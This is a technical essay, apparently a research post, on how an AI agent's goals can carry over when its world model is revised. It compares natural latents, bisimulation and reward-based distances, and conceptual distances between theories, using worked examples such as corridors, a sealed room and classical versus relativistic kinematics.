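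Suppose the channel works with probability w, and the agent chooses either the empty latent or the full copy, X₁, whichever has the smaller error. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gives the formulas for these errors. The empty latent's only error is the mutual information I(X₁; X₂), the number of bits the strings share. The copy's only error is H(X₁ | X₂), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. The two errors always add up to the million bits in X₁.

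| Probability w that the channel works | Error of the empty latent (bits) | Error of the copy (bits) | Chosen latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | empty |
| 0.25 | 249,999 | 750,001 | empty |
| 0.49 | 489,999 | 510,001 | empty |
| 0.51 | 509,999 | 490,001 | copy |
| 0.75 | 749,999 | 250,001 | copy |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | copy |

The choice of latent switches at w = 0.500001. The models with w = 0.49 and w = 0.51 have a divergence of only about 0.001 bits, and models on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close, but the chosen latent still gains or loses a million bits. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 when the message begins with a 1 and 0 otherwise. Below the switch, the agent's model no longer contains a message, so its utility function can only be constant.

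In this case, a wider choice of latents removes the problem. One such latent is "the string at both ends if they match, and 'none' if they differ". Once its value is known, the strings share almost no further information. Someone who sees one end is uncertain only about whether the channel worked, which is at most 1 bit. The total error is therefore at most 2 bits, compared with about 500,000 for either of the other latents at w = 0.5. This latent is also the same function of the observables for every w between 0 and 1, so a utility function attached to it needs no translation.

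The same latent would work for both agents in the tiny-mixtures example. Its total error in either model is about 10⁻¹³ bits, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the errors of the latents in the post. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each, rather than derive one set from the mixture. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) gives a related theorem: if a latent remains approximately natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is approximately natural for each component. The matching-string latent behaves this way. It reduces to the copy when the channel always works, and practically to the empty latent when the channel never works.

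With single bits instead of long strings, widening the choice does not help. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that differ with probability q, and let h(q) be the entropy of an event with probability q. The copy has an error of h(q), and the empty latent has an error of 1 − h(q). No other function of the two bits does better. To show this, let the four possible outcomes be the corners of a square, arranged so that neighbours share one bit. If a function takes different values at two neighbouring corners, someone who sees only the shared bit has uncertainty h(q) about the function's value. The shared bit takes the relevant value half the time, so this adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. A function that isn't constant must change along at least two sides of the square, so its error is at least h(q).

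The best function therefore switches from the copy to the empty latent when h(q) passes one half, at q ≈ 0.11. Harwood and his collaborator Jeremy Gillen found the same kind of switch numerically in another family of distributions, where the best latent changed from a copy to a constant as the correlation weakened. An agent whose utility depends on the shared bit would lose its goal at such a switch, even though its predictions had barely changed. Some commenters on the tiny-mixtures post, however, consider abrupt changes of concept appropriate.

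### Building a latent by resampling

The tiny-mixtures post also considers a more general repair, in which the agent constructs its latent by a fixed procedure instead of choosing one. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes the procedure. For each observable, the agent draws a new value from that observable's probability distribution given all the others. Together, the new values form the latent. If a natural latent exists, every observable contains it along with some noise of its own. Resampling replaces the noise but keeps the natural latent, because the other observables determine it.

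If some latent over three or more observables is approximately natural, the resampled latent's errors are at most a fixed multiple of those of the best such latent. The post tests this on 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity. That quantity explains everything the measurements have in common, and has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits. The resampled latent has a slightly lower redundancy error, 2.131 bits, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits.

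In the tiny-mixtures example, Alice's resampled latent almost always contains the message, while Bob's almost always contains random noise. The amounts of information in the two latents still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob disagree mostly about which values of the latent are likely. Given the same value, their inferences about the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average.

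The post proves a bound of this kind for any two models, but calls it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. If the divergence between the two models over the n observables is D, resampling each observable adds at most another D, so the divergence over the observables and the latent together is at most (n + 1) × D. The average difference in what the latent's values imply about the observables cannot exceed this total. For two observables and a divergence of 50 bits, the limit is 150 bits.

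A bound of 150 bits is too loose to be much use for small variables. But the bound goes to zero as D does, so the meaning of the resampled latent, in this sense, changes continuously with the model. Unlike the earlier argument, this one doesn't require the latent to be nearly natural or the observables to have a fixed length. But like a predictive distance, it depends entirely on the observables, so it doesn't protect a goal about the sealed room.

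Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in comments on their 2025 paper that their theorems are not always robust when the models only approximately agree. They add that a version using Solomonoff induction is robust. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation.

### Latents that the observables do not settle

A resampled latent contains fresh randomness, so even someone who sees all the observables can't work out its value. This makes it a *stochastic* latent. The redundancy condition for stochastic latents is weaker, requiring only that X₂ gives no further information about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa. In an example from a reader of *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent* (2025), the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once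 you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin may add almost no information about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is. Each observable almost completely determines the value of a *deterministic* natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires.

Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, so it matters whether every stochastic latent has a deterministic replacement that is nearly as good. *$500 Bounty Problem* describes a case where this seems possible. The bias of a coin is a stochastic latent because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. One can keep only its first binary digit, which shows whether the bias is above one half, and discard the later digits as mostly noise.

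In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, later found to be flawed, that a replacement always exists with errors at most about nine times larger. The proof relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that resampling a latent from one observable keeps it approximately redundant. To show this, they scaled all the errors down by making the latent uninformative most of the time, then used an approximation that is valid when the differences between two distributions are small relative to the probabilities. Gillen and Harwood pointed out that the scaling shrinks the probabilities as fast as the differences, so the relative differences don't get smaller. They also found a counterexample in which the errors grew by more than the claimed factor, and later one in which the factor was infinite.

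Lorell partly repaired the result two months later, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Its square root is a metric, so Lorell could use the triangle inequality, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence violates. Measured this way, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The original question about Kullback–Leibler errors remained open.

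In August 2026 Lorell settled it with a proof written with the help of AI models and verified by the proof checker Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function of them whose errors as a deterministic latent add up to at most C times the total error of any stochastic latent, where the constant C is the same for all distributions. The first proof gave C = 1771, and others used AI models to reduce it to 698 and then 96. The smallest possible value is at least 1.948, and numerical searches suggest it is close to 2.

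The size of C matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, C = 1771 guarantees only that some function has a total error below 17.7 bits, which is too loose to be useful for a one-bit concept. With C = 96 the limit is 0.96 bits, and with C = 2 it would be 0.02 bits.

Even with a small constant, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the deterministic latent changes continuously with the model. It shows that each model has a good deterministic latent, but not that nearby models have similar ones. As the model changes gradually, a deterministic latent can only stay the same or jump, like a map that sends each new state to a single old state.

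A stochastic latent can avoid the jump. In the example with two single bits, such a latent could reveal X₁ with probability λ and nothing otherwise. Its total error is λ × h(q) + (1 − λ) × (1 − h(q)), which lies between the errors of the copy and the empty latent. As q rises from 0.10 to 0.12, a designer can lower λ steadily from 1 to 0. The agent then moves gradually from one concept to the other, and the latent's error is never more than about 0.06 bits above that of the better of the two. A utility function attached to this latent would fade out instead of vanishing at q = 0.11, but the agent would still end up without its original goal.

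#### Two nearly identical measurements

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how natural a stochastic latent can be when X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, like two noisy measurements of the same quantity. The calculation uses the fact that, for any distribution, the two redundancy errors add up to the information the latent contains about the observables, minus the information the observables share, plus the mediation error. A latent can therefore be highly redundant only if it explains most of what the observables share and contains little other information about them.

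For normal distributions, a latent that satisfies mediation exactly has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each measurement. This bound is 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. If the measurements are identical, however, the error can be zero, because either measurement can serve as the latent. Allowing some mediation error can reduce the largest of the errors to 0.18 bits at ρ = 0.9, but no further. This minimum approaches 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1, then drops to zero at ρ = 1.

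Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the topology, as in Kara and Yüksel's example. As ρ approaches 1, the distributions converge weakly to the distribution for identical measurements. But their total variation distance from it stays at 1 because two different measurements almost never agree exactly.

The bias of a die behaves the same way. After any long run of rolls, a second run of equal length gives about half a bit more information about the bias. So the exact bias is never natural to within much less than half a bit, however long the runs are. A coarser version can be natural to within a much smaller error, which is why Carol's majority result worked so well. The same reasoning suggests that an agent's goal about temperature will carry over more reliably if it depends on whether the room is above 15 degrees than if it depends on the exact temperature. The exception is a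 room very close to 15 degrees, where even small errors can change the answer.

### Models with many concepts

A world model contains many latent variables, each relevant to some observables and not to others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, concerns when two such models must contain the same concepts. According to *Elementary condensation*, the theory's main claim is roughly that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on what its concepts are.

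Eisenstat makes "well enough" precise by labelling each latent variable with the set of observables it helps to produce. Suppose the observables are points on a plane that form four clusters, and the clusters form two pairs. One good model has a latent variable for each pair's position, which affects all the points in both its clusters, and one for each cluster's centre, which affects only that cluster's points. It also has a latent variable for each point's random displacement.

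The model's score for each group of observables is the total entropy of the latent variables that affect at least one member, where each variable's entropy is conditional on the broader variables above it. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the group, since the latent variables have to reproduce those observables. A model that puts everything into a single latent variable has the lowest possible score for the full set of observables but a very poor score for any single one, because describing it requires describing all the others. A *perfect condensation* has the lowest possible score for every group.

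If two models are perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent variable in one, together with the broader variables above it, determines the corresponding collection in the other. Natural latents are the special case in which a single latent variable affects all the observables. Eisenstat proves an approximate version of the result for imperfect scores, which limits how much uncertainty about one model's concepts remains once the other's are known. Information can leak between neighbouring concepts, so recovering one may require a somewhat larger collection from the other model.

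Concepts therefore need not match one to one. Suppose two models describe a random walk, where the position moves up or down by one unit at each step. Each model first records the position at some intermediate time, then at times within each of the resulting intervals, and so on. If the models use different times, no latent variable in one has an exact counterpart in the other. A few positions recorded by the second model still give a good estimate of any position recorded by the first, at least at the coarser levels. A goal about the position at step 500 could then carry over as an average over the likely positions, given those the second model records at steps 490 and 510. This is a probabilistic state map, like the one that split the corridor's central cell between two old cells.

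Eisenstat's theorem, like Wentworth and Lorell's, assumes that both models give the observables the same joint distribution. It limits how much the models' concepts can differ when their predictions are identical, but not how quickly the concepts can change once the predictions begin to differ.

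## Comparing how the models behave: bisimulation

Natural latents relate the concepts of two models whose predictions agree, but the four-cell and five-cell corridors make different predictions. Computer scientists who check programs for errors compare two systems state by state. Two states match if they look alike now and lead, under every action, to matching states with the same probabilities. A matching of this kind is a *bisimulation*, and two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation matches them.

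A state's *label* determines how it looks. For an agent, the natural label is the sensor reading. (If the sensors are noisy, a designer can include the latest reading in the state.) If a new model splits a corridor cell into two equivalent halves, both halves are bisimilar to the original cell.

Exact matching is too strict for comparing models that differ slightly. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) gives an example with four states and one action, in which states must also have equal rewards to match. If no state brings any reward, all four are bisimilar, but if one brings even a tiny reward, it no longer matches the others. Two of the remaining states then match only if they lead to the rewarding state with exactly the same probability. A designer can instead use a distance, which measures how far two models are from matching.

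### Building a distance from couplings

A *coupling* of two probability distributions is a way of pairing their outcomes that preserves the probabilities of each. Suppose one light flashes with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.501. If we pair their outcomes independently, they differ about half the time. In the coupling where they differ least often, both lights flash with probability 0.5, neither does with probability 0.499, and only the second does with probability 0.001, so the outcomes differ 0.1% of the time.

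The distance between a state s of one model and a state t of another is 1 if their labels differ. Otherwise it satisfies

d(s, t) = γ · max over actions of min over couplings of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v)

Here ω(u, v) is the probability that the coupling pairs next state u with next state v, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The distance appears on both sides, so it is a *fixed point* of the formula. One can compute it by starting with a distance of zero between all states with the same label and applying the formula repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds. For the two corridors, each round updates at most 20 pairs of cells, whereas comparing predictions over 44 steps could involve about 10²¹ sequences of readings.

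With γ = 1, the formula can have many solutions. For two states that stay grey forever, it only requires the distance to equal itself, so any distance satisfies it. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, therefore use the smallest solution, which is zero for the grey states. They study systems without actions, such as an agent's model once its policy is fixed. In such systems, the undiscounted distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that two paired runs ever show different labels. With a discount, a mismatch that first appears at step n has weight γⁿ.

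Every action in the corridors has a deterministic outcome, so there is only one coupling. The distance depends on how soon a sequence of actions can produce different readings. From the two left ends, the readings can first differ after three steps, so the discounted distance is 0.9³ = 0.729, the same as the predictive distance for the worst policy. The table gives the distance between each pair of cells.

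| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |

If we send each new cell to the nearest old one, each end cell goes to the corresponding old end, and the central cell is equally near old cells 2 and 3. De Blanc's search, which also looked for models that simulate each other, found the same map, with the central cell split almost evenly between those two. The translated goal is again the right end.

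A designer also needs a single distance between the models. If the agent knows where it starts, the distance between the two starting states is enough. Otherwise, as Visús and colleagues explain, the designer can combine the distances between states with a measure such as the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest distance from any state in either model to the nearest state in the other. For the two corridors this is 0.9, because of the central cell. For corridors of 50 and 51 cells, it is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, while the left ends are about 0.006 apart.

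### Differences that predictions miss

The discounted bisimulation distance between two starting states is at least the discounted predictive distance between them under any policy. If a coupling keeps the readings of two runs equal, their histories are equal too. The chance of a mismatch by step k is therefore at least the total variation distance between histories up to that step.

The bisimulation distance between two models can be larger than their predictive distance. Suppose a grey light turns orange or blue at step 2, with equal probability. In one model, a hidden coin flip decides the colour at step 1, while in the other the colour is undecided until step 2. Both models predict the same readings, so their predictive distance is zero. But after step 1, the first model is in a state that will certainly turn orange or one that will certainly turn blue, and the second model has no exact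 match for either. If we pair either state with the second model's undecided state, the colours have an even chance of differing at step 2, so the bisimulation distance is 0.9² × 0.5, or 0.405.

Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) explain this difference in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*. They show that the bisimulation distance between two systems without actions is the smallest average discounted mismatch between their runs, over all ways of pairing the runs in which neither depends on the other's future. If the pairing could depend on future steps, the hidden coin could be matched with the colour that appears at step 2, and the distance would fall to zero.

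Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on the goal. An agent might care whether a patient's fate is already settled. But two programmers could model the same lottery differently, one having the winning number drawn when sales close and the other when the result is announced, without meaning anything by the difference.

Bisimulation also fails to distinguish the sealed room with a person inside from the empty one. Each state of the occupied model has a counterpart in the empty model with the same sensor reading, and taking the same action in both leads to states that also match, so the distance between the models is again zero. Recording the person in the labels would raise the same problem as the imaginary camera, because the designer must first decide which states contain a person.

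### A slow leak

Suppose one model contains a light that stays grey forever. In another, the light turns orange with probability 0.001 at each step and then stays orange. Without a discount, the distance between the grey states is 1, because the second light will eventually change. The distance is 1 for any probability above zero, so reducing the probability never brings the second model closer to the first.

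The undiscounted distance therefore allows values to jump. An agent could reverse its preferences as soon as it assigns any positive probability to the leak, and its translation would still count as continuous at the model without a leak. The same problem arises with corridors, because any two of different lengths are at distance 1, whether they have 4 and 5 cells or 50 and 51. If the designer considers only corridors, every model is isolated and the continuity requirement rules nothing out.

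The jump is reasonable for some goals. Fatmi and colleagues note that if two states are 0.05 apart, their probabilities of ever reaching an orange state differ by at most 0.05. If an agent cares only whether the light ever turns orange, the two models differ as much as possible.

More often, a designer doesn't know the probabilities exactly and wants to know whether small errors matter. In an example from Fatmi and colleagues, two pairs of states are each 0.05 apart. When a small amount ε is added to some transition probabilities, with others reduced to compensate, one distance rises in proportion to ε, while the other jumps to 1 as soon as ε exceeds zero. Such jumps can only go upwards, so an arbitrarily small change can make two similar states look very different, but not the reverse.

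Fatmi and colleagues prove that the distance between two bisimilar states avoids these jumps, meaning it is continuous in the transition probabilities, exactly when the states are *robustly bisimilar*. Two states are robustly bisimilar if some coupling makes their paired runs reach the same state with probability 1. For example, two identical waiting rooms that both lead into one hall are robustly bisimilar, because the runs meet in the hall and nothing after that can separate them. For states that are not bisimilar, the distance is continuous exactly when some coupling achieves the smallest possible chance of a mismatch and makes all remaining runs meet.

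This condition is very hard to meet in value translation. We can treat two separate models as one system by placing them side by side, but they have no states in common, so their runs can never meet. The undiscounted distance between states of separate models is therefore continuous only if it is 1, so the zero distance between a model and its renamed copy is never continuous.

The paper's algorithm decides whether the distance is continuous for each pair of states, in time polynomial in the number of states. In a 170-state model of a communication protocol, the distance was continuous for only 8.4% of pairs. The check took 38 seconds, slightly less than computing the distances. In several other systems, including a voting algorithm and a random walk, the distance was continuous for all pairs.

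### What the discount favours

Any discount below 1 removes the jump at the model without a leak. If the light turns orange with probability p at each step, the distance between the grey states satisfies d = γ(p + (1 − p)d), which gives

d = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, this distance is 0.0089, and it shrinks to zero as p does. The leak produces the largest distance possible between corresponding states of two models that have the same states and labels and whose transition distributions each differ by at most p in total variation.

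The table shows how the discount affects three comparisons.

| Discount | Left ends, 4 and 5 cells | Left ends, 50 and 51 cells | Leak of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.0057 | 0.0089 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.611 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The leak is a bigger change than adding a cell to the 50-cell corridor at a discount of 0.9, but a smaller one at 0.99. A low discount gives most weight to differences the agent could expose soon, and almost none to a difference 49 steps away.

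Even so, all discounts strictly between 0 and 1 give the same topology. Suppose the distance at 0.9 is ε. Then some coupling keeps the chance of a mismatch within k steps to at most ε/0.9ᵏ, whatever actions the agent takes. At another discount c, these mismatches add at most ε/0.9ᵏ to the distance, and later ones add at most cᵏ⁺¹. Choosing a large enough k and then a small enough ε makes both terms as small as desired. Changing the discount therefore never changes which translations are continuous, although it can change which ones satisfy a Lipschitz bound.

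The distance also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the designer describes the same leak with steps one tenth as long, so the probability per step is about 0.0001. If the discount stays at 0.9 per step, the distance drops from 0.0089 to 0.0009, even though the light behaves the same way in real time. To correct this, the designer can discount by 0.9 per ten short steps, or about 0.99 per step, which gives a distance of 0.0094.

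That correction assumes that both models use the same steps. If only the new model has shorter steps, the comparison fails, because bisimulation matches runs step by step. The old model predicts "middle" after one step right from the left end, but an agent that needs ten short steps to reach the next cell would still read "left end". The distance is already 0.9, even if the corridors are otherwise the same.

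### Adding rewards

A designer can replace the labels with rewards, so that two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to states that do the same. Ferns and colleagues define such a distance within one model. For each action, they add the difference in immediate reward to the discounted expected distance between the next states, using the coupling that makes this expected distance smallest, and take the largest total. They prove that the best achievable values from two states differ by at most this distance, after suitable scaling. The theorem requires the distance's discount factor to be at least as high as the agent's planning discount factor, so a patient agent needs a distance that gives weight to the distant future.

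A discount factor closer to 1 weakens the guarantees. In their paper on infinite state spaces, Ferns and colleagues prove that small changes in a model's rewards and transition probabilities change these distances only slightly. If the rewards stay fixed, no distance changes by more than a multiple of the largest total variation between corresponding transition distributions. This multiple is 180 times the range of rewards at a discount factor of 0.9, and 19,800 times at 0.99.

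Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the distance to states s and s′ of two different models:

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · min over couplings of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v) }

The models must have the same actions but need not share any states. Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality across any three models. They also extend the bound on values, showing that the best achievable values from s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′).

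In the corridor, let the reward at each step be 0.1 times the utility of the agent's cell, so that a policy's value lies between 0 and 1 as before. The old goal is the right end. The table gives the distance between the left ends of the old and new corridors for several possible goals in the new one.

| Utilities of the five new cells | Distance between the left ends |
|---|---|
| Right end: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.384 |
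| Fourth cell: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.656 |
| Either of the last two: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.311 |
| Compromise: 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.192 |
| Indifferent: 0.5 in every cell | 0.5 |

The first three distances equal the largest differences in value we found earlier over all fixed sequences of actions. But the indifferent goal is no longer the closest, because errors at different steps can't cancel as they did when we compared values. The closest goal in the table is a compromise that gives some utility to the fourth cell but still makes the right end the best place to stand.

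Without a discount, all five distances would be infinite, because the agent could produce differences in reward forever. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, study when undiscounted distances are finite. They define the distance as the value of a two-player game in which one player picks actions to expose a difference in reward and the other pairs the outcomes to hide it. This value is unique even when the fixed-point formula has infinitely many solutions. They also argue that people often choose a discount for mathematical convenience, although it can change the objective to favour short-term rewards.

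### Why rewards make the definition circular

We had to assign utilities to the five new cells before we could compute any distance in the table. The value translation assigns these utilities, so until it has run, the new model has no rewards and the distance is undefined.

If the translation supplies the rewards, every translation passes the test for continuity. Let D be the difference between the best achievable values from the two starting states. D is at most d by the theorem of Tao and colleagues, so every translation satisfies a Lipschitz bound with a multiple of 1. For example, suppose the translation moves the goal to the left end of the new corridor, where the agent starts. The best achievable value rises from 0.729 to 1, a change of 0.271. But this bad translation also increases the distance between the models to 1, so the change is well within the bound.

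A designer might instead search all possible utility functions on the new model and choose the one that makes the distance smallest. This removes the circularity, since the search needs only the old utilities. In the corridor, the result would be something like the compromise. But in the sealed-room example, the old utility is 1 while the person is alive with the air on, and 0.01 once the air is off and the person is dead. Suppose the agent learns that the room is empty. The new model still has one state with the air on and one with it off, and giving them utilities of 1 and 0.01 makes the distance zero. The agent would keep supplying air to an empty room, because the search preserves the pattern of rewards without taking into account what the agent was being rewarded for.

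### Checking a proposed translation

Reward-based distances are still useful once another method has proposed a translation, because the designer then has rewards for both models and can ask whether the agent's old plans would still serve the translated goal.

Suppose a state map f sends each new state to an old one, and the agent acts in each new state as it would have acted in the corresponding old state. If its old policy was optimal, Tao and colleagues prove that it loses at most

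2/(1 − γ) · max over new states s′ of d(f(s′), s′)

compared with the best policy for the new model and goal. If the old policy was not optimal, the bound has another term that grows with its shortfall. In tests on random models with 20 states and 5 actions, this bound held consistently, while an earlier measure of similarity failed to bound the loss.

In the corridor, let the translated goal be the right end, and let f map each new cell to the nearest old cell in the label-based table, with the central cell mapped to old cell 2. The largest reward-based distance between a new cell and its counterpart is 0.426. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 20 × 0.426, or about 8.5. But no policy's value exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. The actual loss is zero because the old policy of going right from every cell is still optimal.

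The bound is more useful for small revisions. Suppose the new model has the same four cells, but each step fails with probability 0.001. Corresponding cells are then at most 0.009 apart, so the agent loses at most 0.18 by keeping its old policy. A small bound is therefore some reassurance, but a large one is no evidence against a translation. As the discount γ approaches 1, the multiple 2/(1 − γ) grows without limit.

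*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the distance and the bound to models with different actions, which would matter if the agent's body changed. It matches each action in one model to the closest action in the other. This matching can hide a real difference when the actions have not changed. For example, a four-cell corridor with its goal at the right end would be at distance zero from one with its goal at the left end, because "left" in one could match "right" in the other.

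Even a perfect result shows only that the agent's plans carry over to the new goal, not that the new goal is about the right things. The mistaken goal for the empty room, for example, passes with a distance of zero, and the old policy is optimal for it.

### Choosing the topology that keeps behaviour continuous

Continuity needs only a topology, so a designer could skip the distance and choose a topology under which behaviour changes continuously. Economists have done this for players in games. A player's *type* consists of beliefs about the facts, about the other player's beliefs, about the other player's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. In *Topologies on types* (2006), Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris look for a topology in which two types are close if they behave similarly in every game.

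They show why comparing types' beliefs level by level, an obvious choice, fails. In one game, two players each decide whether to invest. If conditions are good and both invest, each gains 1. A player who invests in bad conditions, or alone, loses 2. If it is common knowledge that conditions are good, investing is a reasonable choice. In a sequence of types for whom more and more levels of this knowledge hold, but never all of them, beliefs converge level by level to common knowledge. Yet none of these types can justify investing, even if the player is willing to accept an expected loss of up to 0.5.

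Even in a simple game, the best action can change abruptly, as it can for an agent choosing between two almost equally good rooms. Dekel and colleagues therefore consider how much loss a player must tolerate for an action to be justifiable. In their *strategic topology*, a sequence of types converges if this amount converges for every action in every finite game. It is the coarsest topology defined by a metric that gives the continuity they want, so it separates types no more than necessary. They note that a very fine topology would make continuity trivial but leave no way to approximate one type by another. According to *Uniform topologies on types* (2010), the strategic topology allows as many small changes in beliefs as possible without making behaviour discontinuous.

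For value translation, this suggests that two models should be close if every policy has nearly the same value in both, whatever the goal. If goals depend only on histories of actions and readings, this gives the same topology as the discounted predictive distance with the worst policy. A goal could give utility 1 to a single finite history and 0 to all others, so if values converge for every goal, the probability of each finite history must converge under every policy. Conversely, if these probabilities converge, so do all discounted values, because there are only finitely many histories up to any given step and later steps have little weight. The occupied and empty rooms are therefore still at distance zero.

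Goals about hidden states are harder to include. Dekel and colleagues vary the actions and payoffs freely, but all their types have beliefs about the same fixed set of facts, so a payoff that depends on those facts means the same thing for every type. Two world models with different states have no such common set, so a goal defined on one has no meaning in the other until someone translates it. Choosing a translation first and then adopting the coarsest topology that makes it continuous would not rule out any translation, because such a topology always exists, even for a translation that swaps the two ends of the corridor.

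## Comparing the structure of the models

Predictive and bisimulation distances are both zero between the model in which the sealed room contains a person and the model in which it is empty. A designer could instead compare the objects, concepts and causal links inside the two models. A *structural distance* of this kind can separate models that make the same predictions but differ on what exists. It also matches how scientists revise theories. When physicists gave up the ether, the medium they had thought light travelled through, they removed one concept and redefined several others.

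### Counting the concepts between two theories

*Distances Between Formal Theories* (Friend, Khaled et al., 2018) counts the concepts that separate two theories. A theory here is a set of sentences in a logical language, and a concept is anything definable in that language, regardless of how the definition is worded. Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if each can define the other's terms, so that translating any sentence into the other theory and back gives an equivalent sentence. For example, a theory of "less than" is definitionally equivalent to a theory of "less than or equal to", because each relation can be defined from the other.

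The *conceptual distance* between two theories is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. A step either adds one new relation, without making anything new provable in the old vocabulary, or undoes such an addition. Moving between definitionally equivalent theories counts as zero steps, and the distance is infinite if no finite number of steps connects the two theories. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Friend and colleagues also considered counting axioms, but several axioms can always be joined into one with "and", so the count is not very informative.

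If the distance between the old and new theories is zero, they are definitionally equivalent, so an agent can restate any goal exactly by replacing each term with its definition.

The main example comes from physics. Late nineteenth-century classical kinematics describes motion with an absolute time and an ether at absolute rest, and special relativity has neither. *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic* (Lefever and Székely, 2017) writes both theories as axioms about observers, light signals and coordinates. It proves that relativity becomes definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics once it gains a single concept, a class of observers at absolute rest, whose clocks can then define absolute time. Classical kinematics also allows observers that move faster than light, but removing them gives a definitionally equivalent theory, so they do not add to the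 distance between classical kinematics and relativity, which is exactly 1.

No theory lies between classical kinematics and special relativity. *On Andréka's Conjecture that special relativity is the only possible conceptual reduct* (Madarász, Stannett and Székely, 2025) proves that if relativity gains any classical concept it could not already define, it gains all of them. The proof compares symmetries, the transformations of spacetime that preserve a theory's basic relations. A theory with fewer concepts has more symmetries, so an intermediate theory would need a symmetry group between those of the two theories, and no such group exists. An agent therefore cannot get from classical kinematics to relativity by removing concepts in stages, unless it brings in concepts from outside both theories.

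### When every distance is a whole number

Conceptual distances are whole numbers or infinite, so the only theories within 0.5 of a given theory are the ones definitionally equivalent to it. Apart from these equivalents, every theory is isolated, so continuity doesn't limit how values change when the agent gains or loses a concept.

A Lipschitz bound does limit these changes, but it is hard to choose a sensible multiple. Friend and colleagues prove that if two theories have finitely many basic relations and rule out worlds with only one object, their distance is either infinite or at most 2. This is because one relation can encode several. To combine relations R and S, one defines a new relation with two extra places. It stands for R when the same object fills both extra places, and for S when different objects do. Repeating this combines any finite number of relations into one. One step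 can then remove everything specific to the old theory, and a second can add everything specific to the new one.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the designer lets values change by at most 0.1 per concept. Values can then differ by at most 0.2 between any two of these theories that are a finite distance apart, however little the theories have in common. If the designer allows a change of 1 per concept, the bound rules nothing out.

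Infinite distances cause the opposite problem, because a Lipschitz bound places no limit on how values change across them. No step can change the number of objects, because the sentence "there are exactly four objects" uses no relation except equality. Friend and colleagues conclude that the full theories of two finite structures of different sizes are always infinitely far apart. If the objects are cells, this applies to the corridors with four and five cells, and to those with 50 and 51.

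For the sealed room, the distance depends on how the designer writes the theories. If the objects are moments in time and the person is alive at exactly the moments when the air is on, "alive" can be defined as "air on", and the distance between the occupied and empty models is zero. If the person's mood can also vary while the air is on, the occupied model has a concept that the empty one lacks, so the distance is 1. If the theories instead list the things in the building, one list is longer than the other and the distance is infinite.

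### A goal that mentions absolute rest

Even when two theories are exactly 1 apart, the effect on a goal can range from none to complete loss. Suppose an agent gives up classical kinematics for relativity, and its goal is to keep a probe at absolute rest, with utility 1 at rest and 0 otherwise. In relativity, a symmetry can turn any constant velocity below the speed of light into any other. A translation that relies only on the structure of the model must give all these velocities the same utility, so the agent no longer cares how the probe moves.

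If this shared utility is c, the value of bringing the probe to rest changes from 1 to c, and the value of leaving it in motion changes from 0 to c. At least one of these changes must be 0.5 or more, so no such translation can satisfy a Lipschitz bound below 0.5 per concept. An agent that wants a light signal to connect two events can keep its goal unchanged through the same revision, because both theories contain that relation.

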